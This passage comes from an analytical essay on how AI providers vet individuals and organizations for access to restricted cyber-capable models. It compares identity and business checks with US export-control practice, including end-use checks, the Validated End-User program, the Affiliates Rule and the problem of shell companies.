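So for four days a Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the list but not otherwise, though her nationality was the same in both cases. The government had in effect let her employer vouch for her, and Anthropic could act on this because it already knew which organizations were its customers.

Anthropic could have verified every user's nationality in advance, but that would have meant collecting documents from a very large number of users in case a government someday asked. It also would have helped only with people who log in to Claude directly, and much of the traffic comes from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the restriction could also reach foreign employees who use a model indirectly,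 through an internal tool or an autonomous agent. Anthropic might see a request from a bank's coding tool without seeing which of the bank's programmers had caused it, which only the bank could work out.

Mythos 5 is a clearer example than Fable 5. Anthropic had given access only to a small group of partners it chose itself, yet it had to cut them off too. It evidently did not know the nationality of everyone at those organizations who used the model, even though it knew the organizations well. The shutdown does not prove that providers can't collect this information, because Anthropic had no time to try. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have asked its partners to restrict access to US persons and certify that they had done so, but it would again have been trusting each organization's word about its people.

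Nationality may also have been the wrong fact to check. Lutnick said he worried that the models would end up with foreign military intelligence. The three men in the Georgia case, one of them a serving soldier, were US nationals and would have passed a nationality test, but they gave North Korean workers access to American computer networks.

### The cost to the people who verify

Checking people more thoroughly means collecting more data about them, which makes a breach more harmful. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2025 hackers broke into 5CA, a customer support contractor, and got the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users who had submitted them for age checks. A person can replace a stolen passport with some trouble, but can't replace their face. Anthropic's privacy policy covers a template of facial geometry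 that its verification system makes from a user's selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

Anthropic has tried to limit the identity data it holds. Persona keeps the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic also says it won't use them for training. Keeping the data at Persona protects users if someone breaks into Anthropic, but not if someone breaks into Persona, which OpenAI also uses.

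In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an openly accessible server and used them to list 269 kinds of check that the company can run, including facial comparisons against watchlists. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were ordinary website code already present on users' devices and that no client needs every check. No personal data appears to have leaked in that incident. People were reasonably worried about how much a company can do with a user's face and passport without the user seeing it.

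Some people can't verify at all. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports, and Anthropic accepts them from most countries. Neither company accepts digital driver's licenses, although NIST gives them as an example of identity evidence. In a forum post, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer wrote that OpenAI's check had rejected the developer's Taiwanese ID because it was in Chinese and the account was in English. The developer changed the account to match the English name on a passport but could not try again. This is only one user's report, but OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it cannot give further details about a particular decision.

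NIST's guidelines require the proofing services that follow them to have a policy for applicants without enough evidence, and a complaints process that applicants can easily find. A service can use a "trusted referee", someone trained to judge unusual cases such as a recent change of name. It can also accept a reference from a person who knows the applicant. AI companies don't have to follow these guidelines, and referees cost money. But if a company requires verified identity to use a security tool, it can keep out a legitimate defender whose name doesn't match across two alphabets, while a competent fraudster will have made sure that the names match.

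### Proving personhood without giving a name

Some researchers think providers could get much of the benefit without collecting the documents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks each person once and gives them at most one credential. The holder then uses it to create a separate pseudonym at each service. The service can tell that one person is behind the pseudonym, but not who, and it can't link the pseudonym to those the person uses elsewhere.

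This would suit OpenAI's one-ID rule well, because OpenAI could allow one organization per credential without seeing a passport. A ban could also last, provided the credential always produced the same pseudonym at OpenAI and the issuer never gave the person a new one.

Somebody still has to do the original check, and the method determines who is left out. World ID, an existing system of this general kind, uses biometrics to make sure people are unique, which brings back something privacy advocates wanted to avoid. The design in *Clear Human Web* instead relies on government identity data in a digital wallet, which excludes people who lack that data or a personal device to keep it on. It also gives the state a new power, since it can stop people from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data.

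The credential does not solve the lending problem either. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of what it takes for one party to pose as many, notes that such systems' guarantees hold only if people cannot resell or share the credential, or have automated agents generate it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a holder might hand a verified account to an AI agent. *zk-X509* (2026), a design for anonymous identity checks on blockchains, makes the more general point that no cryptography can stop a willing user from letting someone else use a credential.

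*zk-X509* also suggests that certificates with legal standing may do more than purely cryptographic ones to discourage lending, because the owner can be liable for what a borrower does. That is a problem for anonymous credentials if the aim is to control a dangerous capability. A provider that knows only a pseudonym can't check the holder's past security work or compare a name with a sanctions list, and if the holder breaks into a hospital's network, the provider has no name to give the police. A personhood credential could keep one person from opening a thousand ordinary accounts, but the provider would probably still want to know who holds an account for a model that writes working exploits.

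## What does vetting an organization establish?

An employer can provide some of the authority and accountability that a check on an individual leaves out. Suppose a hospital wants to use a restricted model to attack its own network and find vulnerabilities before a criminal does. The hospital can authorize the test because it runs the network, but an engineer doesn't gain that authority by proving their identity. The hospital also signs the contract with the AI company, and it can discipline or fire an engineer who misuses the model.

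An organization usually has more money to lose than a person does, and penalties for export violations can exceed what any employee could pay. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the bureau had reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on a US trade blacklist. It had also fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exports to blacklisted companies.

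However, how much a penalty deters a company depends on the company's size. The legal maximum is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A fine of $374,000 could close a ten-person security firm, but a large bank would barely notice it, and Peters argued that the current limits are too low to deter violators. An AI company can't impose fines. It can cut a customer off and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but these threats would do little to deter a company with no assets or reputation to lose.

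### What each record proves

In a KYB check, the provider compares what an organization says about itself with records kept by others. OpenAI may check a submission against official registration or tax records, examine documents and screen the company for legal and other risks. It then approves the submission, declines it or asks for more information. Each item the organization supplies establishes a different fact about it.

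| What the organization supplies | What it shows if it checks out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and registration number | A legal body with that name exists | Whether the applicant has any connection to it |
| Address | Where to send a legal notice | Whether anyone works there |
| Tax number | The tax authority has a record of the same company | Whether the company does the work it describes |
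| Proof that the applicant may act for the company | The company stands behind this application | Who else will use the model |
| Email account on the company's domain | The applicant controls a mailbox there | The applicant's job and seniority |
| Description of activities and intended use | What the company has promised to do | Whether it will keep the promise |

A fraudster can copy the name, number and address of a real engineering firm from a public register, so all three will match the official record. The fraud should fail when the provider asks for proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the firm, or for an account on the firm's own email domain, which Anthropic expects organizations to use if they have one. Like the selfie in a check on a person, this step connects the applicant to the documents.

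Business verification is weak evidence that a company is good at security. OpenAI also requires it from advertisers, whose skill at finding software flaws is irrelevant. A company register doesn't list the networks a company may lawfully attack, so a provider that cares about authorization has to ask about it separately. All the records can also be in order while someone else secretly controls the company.

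### Who chooses the users

After approval, an administrator at the customer organization largely chooses who gets access. OpenAI may limit that choice, since its onboarding confirmation should identify the approved models and who can use them. For API projects, only an owner of the whole API organization can turn on Daybreak; owning a project is not enough.

Anthropic advises its customers to treat each grant like any other privileged access. It suggests Red Team Access for penetration testers and offensive researchers, Defense Access for the rest of the security team and for developers and other employees who do related work, and neither for anyone else. The administrator has to decide which employees belong in each group.

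There are good reasons to let the customer choose which of its staff get access. A hospital's head of security knows who tests the network and who recently resigned, and an AI company could learn this only by asking her. The Commerce Department relied on similar knowledge in June 2026, when it let approved institutions give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5.

But the administrator often approves groups instead of individuals. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an owner creates a role and chooses which groups receive it, and users can also get OpenAI's roles through groups. Anyone who joins the group later presumably gets the access too. Whoever maintains the membership list then makes part of the trust decision, and that person may work in IT and not know about the program.

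One approval can cover many people. Suppose a bank with 60,000 employees gives Defense Access, which has no default limit on users, to 3,000 developers and security staff. Anthropic has checked the bank and the one person who applied. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse the model given the chance (an invented figure), a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The chance is about 7% for the 75 users allowed under Red Team Access and about 2.5% for the 25 allowed under Specialized Access. A limit on users is crude, but it reduces this risk even if the provider knows nothing about them.

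Anthropic's two higher tiers also rely on employers to attest to background checks. These checks typically look for a criminal record and confirm earlier jobs, though many countries limit by law what employers may look into. Defense Access doesn't require the attestation, so the 3,000 people at the bank could use it without anyone attesting that they had been checked. A bank probably vets its staff anyway, but a software company might not.

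Even an honest attestation has limits. A background check can come back clean if the employee used somebody else's identity, as the North Korean workers did. The check also covers only the employee's past, and she may become dangerous later because she needs money or hates her boss. The employer is more likely than the provider to notice such a change. A false attestation would at least give Anthropic a reason to end the access.

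Outside contractors are harder to vouch for because they answer to another employer. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application to the program. The customer's administrator then doesn't have to vouch for people the customer neither hired nor checked.

### Licenses, promises and visits

For decades, export authorities have trusted companies to use dangerous things properly. When a US exporter needs a license to sell a controlled item, it tells the Bureau of Industry and Security who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the item for. The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement declaring how and where it will use the item. Like an attestation about background checks, the statement is a promise that somebody can later hold against the company that signed it.

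The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also attach conditions to a license. In January 2026, it changed its policy on selling certain AI chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples of the chips. The buyer needs physical security and know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. BIS thus expects the buyer to vet its own users, much as OpenAI expects an administrator to.

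Sometimes the government goes to look. An end-use check is a visit to the foreign company that has, or is about to receive, a controlled item. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how the checks work. An analyst first picks a risky shipment from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer then visits to confirm that the item is there and that the company is using it as intended. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision:

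- "Favorable" means that the company is complying with the license and the regulations.
- "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as an item that had gone to somebody else.
- "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't finish, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

After an unfavorable or unverified result, the analyst is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list so that its future licenses get more scrutiny. An unfavorable result should also lead to an investigation.

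According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before the item shipped. Most therefore took place after shipment, whereas a KYB check takes place before the customer has done anything. A later visit is more expensive, but it tests what the company did with the item and not just what it promised.

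The previous year's total was a little over 1,440 checks in 60 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). When it made that request in June 2025, BIS had only 12 officers abroad, in ten cities including Beijing, Dubai and Istanbul. Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, so 12 of them would have averaged about 135 each. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for money to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65.

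In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 676 checks connected to Russia or Belarus, 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cited the share that weren't favorable, almost 20%, as evidence that the checks work. That share doesn't measure how many companies misuse controlled goods in general, because analysts chose these shipments for looking risky. The State Department runs a separate program for weapons exports, Blue Lantern. Slightly under a third of the cases Blue Lantern closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

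The checks reach very few shipments. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit after shipment, or about one in 14,600, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS has objected to such comparisons because most US exports fall outside its authority and many of the rest, such as farm products, pose little risk. The share of risky shipments that gets a visit must be higher, but nobody has published it.

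Poor follow-up may be a worse problem than low coverage. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the tracking system, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Another 38 had stayed open for more than a year. BIS managers learned about this from the auditors. Analysts had also left the Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks off the watch list. In the audit of Russia and Belarus, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General describes a company that ignored a request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. BIS staff recommended adding it to a public list of unverified companies, but nobody did. An AI company that re-checks its customers could easily repeat this mistake if bad results never reach the people who can withdraw access.

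### The Validated End-User program

Applying for a license for every shipment is a burden on a factory that constantly needs new equipment. In 2007, BIS created a standing approval for such companies, called Validated End-User status. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the company, and if it approves, suppliers can ship to the company without a license for each order. The approval names the company, the facilities that may receive shipments and the items they may receive, so it doesn't cover the company's other factories.

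The government later extended the program to data centers. In January 2025, the broad AI Diffusion Rule updated the data center version and set baseline security obligations that were to start a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. According to Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

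The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China* (2025) removed validated end-user status from the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix and from Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), even though BIS didn't accuse them of misusing anything. The change was published in September and took effect after 120 days. BIS expected it to produce about 1,000 extra license applications a year, which gives some idea of how much work the standing approvals had saved.

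In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the old arrangement as a loophole. Under the new licenses, the bureau controls the factories' capacity and technology level. Good behavior could not protect the factories once the government changed its mind about what equipment they should have.

Samsung and SK hynix lost their standing approval, but their factories kept their supplies, at least at first. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government gave both Korean companies an annual license to bring in equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, also lost its status at the end of 2025.

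### Inspecting a chip and inspecting an answer

AI companies have good reason to copy the Validated End-User program's practice of naming particular sites. An OpenAI project or an Anthropic workspace can serve as the equivalent of the approved factory. A bank's penetration testers then get access to the model inside one workspace, but its marketing department does not, even though the bank is approved.

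It also makes sense to recheck a company after approval, because a KYB check describes it on one day, and it may later change owners, close its security team or go out of business. A provider could search the company register again every few months at little cost. Or, as with the annual licenses, it could let each grant of access expire unless the customer shows that it still qualifies.

The comparison fails when there is nothing to inspect. If a company bought 100 servers, an officer can visit and count them, and a missing server is evidence that something went wrong. If an engineer asks a model for an exploit and emails the answer to a friend, the company still has its own copy, so an officer who searched the building would find nothing missing.

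The AI company has better evidence in another respect, because every request passes through its servers. It can log every request unless it has agreed not to keep a customer's data, while BIS sends an officer to check only a tiny share of shipments. But the log contains only requests and answers. It may show that someone at a security firm asked for a way into a hospital's patient portal, without showing whether the hospital had agreed to a test.

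A visit is a poor way to answer that question, but a provider could check the log against the customer's paperwork by picking some of the logged requests and asking for the written permission behind each test. In-house red teams in Anthropic's program already promise to get advance approval for every test, so they should have records to show. A customer could forge the paperwork, but the provider could check with the system's owner.

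The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has faced a similar problem with chips. A server can be where the exporter said it would be while a customer in another country uses it over the internet, so counting the servers would not reveal the remote use. In November 2026, BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if the exporter knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

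Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the license requirement also covers a data center that starts serving such customers after its chips are in place, once the computing power passes a set threshold. Data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license. Knowing where the chips were was no longer enough, so BIS now also relies on the data center to know who is using them.

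### Small defenders

One objection to vetting organizations is that it favors large ones. A big bank has lawyers to read the terms, a compliance department to collect the certificates and an account representative to call when an application stalls. A volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on has none of these, yet a flaw in that software may endanger the bank as much as a flaw in its own code. Vetting the organization also adds little security in a one-person company, because the administrator who chooses the users is the only user.

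AI companies can reply that their lowest tiers are open to individuals, and Anthropic can add that it doesn't require smaller testing firms to be accredited for Red Team Access. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants correct mistakes and reapply after seven days. An organization that applies for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies.

Some small organizations may not need their own approval. An approved security firm can ask Anthropic for permission to offer a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never instructs the model or sees its raw output. A clinic with no security team could therefore benefit from Claude while Anthropic vets only the firm. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to an organization's internal work and excludes security services sold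 to others, so the firm couldn't use it to serve the clinic.

This reply is convincing for ordinary defense, where an individual can get a useful tier of access with an ID and a reasonable account of her work. It is weaker for penetration testing. A skilled freelancer who wants Anthropic's Red Team tier could register a company, but without an outside credential in the company's name, she would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester. Anthropic would lose some protection if it dropped the wait, because the wait also hinders someone who set up a company last week just to pass the check.

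## How do shell companies get through checks on organizations?

A shell company has no staff or business of its own. Many shells are lawful. A property developer, for instance, may put each building into a separate company so that one bad investment doesn't bankrupt the others. But a customer whom a provider would refuse under their own name can also use a shell to apply. Even a shell set up last week just to pass a check can look as real on paper as a hospital, because it has a registration number, an address and a director who can sign forms.

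A provider can ask applicants to prove that they may act for the company. This catches a fraudster who has copied a real firm's details from a public register, but not someone who controls a shell company, because that person can authorize the application. The provider also needs to know the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company and who may not be named in its papers.

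A shell company's listed directors and shareholders may be nominees, people who let others use their names. In December 2009, Thai authorities found North Korean weapons aboard a cargo plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand company had leased the plane, and its listed director worked at a Burger King in Auckland. GT Group, a firm that sets up companies for clients, had created the company. Investigators could not tell from the director's name who was behind the shipment.

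Screening against a list of banned names doesn't solve the problem either, because a new company isn't on the list yet. Exporters need a license to supply specified goods to foreign companies on the US government's Entity List. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the government listed those too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), this approach could encourage companies to create new foreign affiliates to get around the restrictions. The bureau then had to identify each new affiliate and publish another rule to list it.

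Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) calls shell companies a "whack-a-mole" problem. In many countries, registering a company can take only days, while adding one to the Entity List requires evidence and a majority vote by a committee from several government departments.

### The firms that sell companies

Many people who want a company buy one from an incorporation firm. To prevent anonymous ownership, international standards say these firms are supposed to collect proof of the customer's identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games* that these firms, more than governments, determine whether anyone can trace a shell company to its owner.

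The three researchers tested the firms by posing as customers. In the first round, in 2011 and 2012, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to the customer. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and which documents it asked for.

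Findley and colleagues found that in 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Telling a firm about the rules did not make it more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties.

These averages make the system look stronger than it is, because a dishonest customer needs only one careless seller. If each firm that replied had an independent 22% chance of asking for no documents, someone with ten replies would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that asked for none. Tightening the rules in one country would not help much if customers could buy their companies in another.

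The researchers also varied what the invented customers said. According to AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary of results from more than 3,500 of the emails, firms were less likely to comply when the customer offered extra money. Mentioning terrorism or the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies, but it also reduced compliance. Presumably some firms stopped answering, which would lower both numbers.

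*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which used data from 1,639 incorporation firms in 176 countries, found that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Firms in OECD countries also complied less than those in developing countries. An AI provider that trusts a company because it comes from a rich country may therefore be favoring places where it is easier to own a company anonymously.

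The experiment measured replies to emails, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The 48% figure also comes from the first round, which is old, so it may not describe the market today. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 requests.

### Adding up the owners

One way to deal with new subsidiaries is to extend a restriction automatically to any company that restricted companies mostly own. The US Treasury has long done this for financial sanctions, with a 50% ownership threshold. In September 2025, BIS adopted the same threshold for the Entity List in its Affiliates Rule.

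The rule adds together the holdings of different listed companies. Suppose two of them own 30% and 25% of a foreign firm. A check on each owner separately would clear the firm because neither has a majority, but their combined 55% puts it under the Entity List restrictions. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply.

Chains of companies are harder to judge. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 60% of company B, which owns 60% of company C. A's financial interest in C is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, which looks like a minority stake. But A can usually choose B's directors, who can use B's 60% stake to choose C's directors. A may therefore control all of C while receiving only 36% of C's profits.

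BIS avoids the problem by testing each ownership link separately. The listed company owns at least half of the second company, so the restrictions extend to the second company. The second company owns at least half of the third, so they extend to the third as well. If the chain had five 60% links, the listed company's financial interest in the last company would be only 7.8%, but the restrictions would still apply.

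The rule's own example uses smaller holdings. Two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, exactly half in total, and Company C owns half of Company D. Multiplying the percentages gives the listed companies a 25% interest in Company D, but the rule still restricts Company D.

A company can influence another without owning half of it. BIS therefore treats a significant minority holding, or directors who sit on both boards, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation. The committee can also list a firm that falls below the ownership threshold if it has specific evidence of a risk.

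This arithmetic doesn't work if the owners are secret. Under the rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds. If it can't, it has to resolve the warning sign, get a license or find an applicable exception. Exporters face strict liability, so the government can penalize a forbidden export even if the exporter didn't realize it was forbidden. This gives exporters a good reason to look, but an honest search can still miss a listed owner concealed by a nominee.

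### An ownership rule that is on hold

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. On November 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The rule would have returned automatically in November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

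In December 2026, the old standard applies again, and a legally separate subsidiary generally isn't covered by its parent's listing unless BIS lists it too. BIS suspended the ownership test in a trade negotiation, so the suspension doesn't show that the test failed. An AI company that relied on the government's rule would have had to change its checks at least twice in 14 months.

The rule might not help an AI company much even when in force. It covers exports, and BIS earlier advised that using software remotely generally isn't an export. A provider that sells access to a model running on its own servers may therefore have to decide for itself whether a customer's ownership matters.

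In November 2026, BIS chose a different test for remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement depends on where the data center's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The data center doesn't have to add up ownership percentages, but it still has to trace the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent.

### Two policies for Chinese-owned customers

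Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership in September 2025. It already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but said some were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that the new restriction also covered these companies' overseas operations. According to RTÉ, it applies to entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions Anthropic does not serve.

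Anthropic's threshold is more than 50% ownership, while BIS's is 50% or more. A joint venture that a Chinese company and a Singaporean company own equally would fall outside Anthropic's rule, but BIS would restrict it if the Chinese company were on the Entity List. Anthropic's rule is broader in one respect, because it applies even if the Chinese owner isn't on any list.

OpenAI and Google are less restrictive. In July 2026, they confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because US export controls target specific entities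 and places, and Singapore wasn't restricted.

These subsidiaries weren't secret shells, and the reports cover AI services in general, with no claim that any subsidiary had elevated access. A KYB check could have confirmed that each one was a Singapore company and identified its parent. The provider would still have had to decide what to do with that information.

OpenAI's answer is to monitor such customers. It lets companies with Chinese owners use its products in places where it can monitor compliance, and said a company's origin is not the only factor, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI also said that in June it cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

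That case can support either policy. OpenAI noticed suspicious behavior and acted on it, which is how monitoring should work. But it acted after the users had received some of the answers, which it can't take back. Monitoring therefore seems better suited to ordinary access, where many harms build up over thousands of requests, than to a model that can produce a dangerous exploit in one session.

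Anthropic's stricter policy depends on finding out who owns a company. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, says Anthropic stepped up enforcement after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to get around its restrictions. Anthropic has acknowledged that the ban is hard to enforce. One reason may be that its standard business verification doesn't include a company's owner, so Anthropic has to identify the owner some other way.

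Anthropic also uses criteria other than ownership percentage when deciding who gets elevated access to cyber capabilities. It says it must be able to confirm "who an organization is and what it does", and it may exclude an organization whose main business isn't cyber defense. These criteria, along with its caution about diversion and military customers, let it refuse a company that is only 20% Chinese-owned but does all its work for a foreign military. But applicants can't calculate in advance whether they qualify, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic treats similar companies alike.

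Requiring applicants to show evidence of their work helps keep out shell companies even when the provider never discovers who owns them. A company with no business will struggle to show recent client work or credit for finding a software flaw, both of which Anthropic accepts as evidence for its Red Team tier. But a front company with real engineers and customers could meet the same requirements.

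### Intermediaries in two chip cases

Prosecutions over advanced AI chips show what can reveal a false customer whose registration looks normal. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China without licenses. They allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida.

Prosecutors said that Janford Realtor, despite its name, had never been involved in a real estate deal. They alleged that the group lied about where 400 AI chips would go and sent them to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two later attempts. The company's Florida registration was genuine, but a seller could not have learned the chips' destination from it. A seller might have learned more by asking why a real estate company needed hundreds of AI chips.

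According to prosecutors, the group also received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The transfers were suspicious in combination with a large order for controlled chips from a business that had no use for them. The transfers alone don't prove anything, because a real property company in Florida could have Chinese investors.

In the other case, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them, but investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China. Comparing one form with another might have revealed nothing because the paperwork was false, but the bank records indicated who the customer was.

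An AI provider can make similar comparisons because it knows which account pays, what work the applicant described and, usually, what users ask the model to do. If a firm says it protects Canadian clinics, but a company in another country pays for its access and all its requests concern foreign power stations, the provider has reason to ask questions. The comparison works even if a nominee director has a valid passport. But it works best after access begins, because a new applicant has no history of requests.

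### Asking cloud companies to identify owners

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses, and keep a written program for checking customers. Providers would also have to report certain cases in which foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

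The proposal defines a beneficial owner as a person who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. At most four people can meet the 25% threshold, and nobody would meet it in a firm with five equal partners, which is one reason to ask about control as well.

The cloud proposal's 25% threshold is lower than the 50% in the Affiliates Rule because providers would use it to identify a customer's owners, whether or not those owners are dangerous. The 50% threshold is used to decide whether to restrict a company because of owners the government already considers dangerous.

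The cloud duty is still a proposal, and President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. The duty concerns infrastructure on which customers can run their own software, so it probably would not cover a company that sells only access to a finished model. A final rule might therefore cover the cloud company that hosts a model but not the AI company that decides who may use it.

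In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks only on customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. They argued that cloud access allows finer control than selling chips, because a provider can restrict a particular customer and stop the service if a problem appears later, while a buyer keeps the chip.

Their threshold makes sense for training, which uses a lot of computing power. It fits elevated access less well, since a hacker may need very little computing power to get one working exploit from a model. For elevated access, an AI company would do better to base the depth of its ownership check on the tier of access the customer wants.

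A provider that looks for a company's owners gets little help from public records in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in 2024, and the Treasury expected it to cover about 32 million existing companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report.

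So a new shell company in Delaware doesn't have to report its owners to the Treasury. AI companies couldn't have searched the Treasury's database even under the original plan, which gave access mainly to government agencies and, with a customer's consent, to banks. They have to ask applicants for ownership documents or buy data from a commercial service. Both may help with an honest company whose ownership is complicated, but applicants supply the documents themselves, and commercial data may be no better than the registers it draws on.

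### Costs and honest customers

Tracing owners costs much more than searching a list of names. In the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that exporters may need more time and money, especially when a private company's ownership isn't public. It expected the main Entity List provisions to produce only about 170 extra license applications a year, so most of the work would probably fall on companies that research their customers' owners and find nothing wrong.

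A large AI company has the resources to trace the owners of customers seeking its most dangerous tools. Each approval for Anthropic's Specialized Access, for example, already covers few people and gets an in-depth review. Tracing the owners of every company that buys an ordinary API key would take far more work and delay many customers who pose little risk.

Ownership rules can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. If a Chinese company bought 51% of a Singapore hospital, the hospital's security team might lose access even though the team and its work hadn't changed. Anthropic might reply that the new owner could order the team to hand over what it learns. That is a reasonable concern about an owner subject to a government's demands, but it doesn't show that the owner will give such an order.

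BIS tried to limit this kind of harm. Its rule let an affiliate ask for an exclusion, which the committee could grant if it found no significant risk of diversion. The Entity List also includes some addresses where many suspicious companies operate. BIS did not restrict an affiliate elsewhere just because its parent used one of those addresses, since a mailing-address provider may serve many unrelated companies.

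Controls on whole countries are easier to apply but affect more honest buyers. In its November 2026 chip rule, BIS cited diversion risks when it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirements exclude qualifying companies that have headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. A Malaysian university that has never diverted a chip may now need a license because other buyers might divert theirs.

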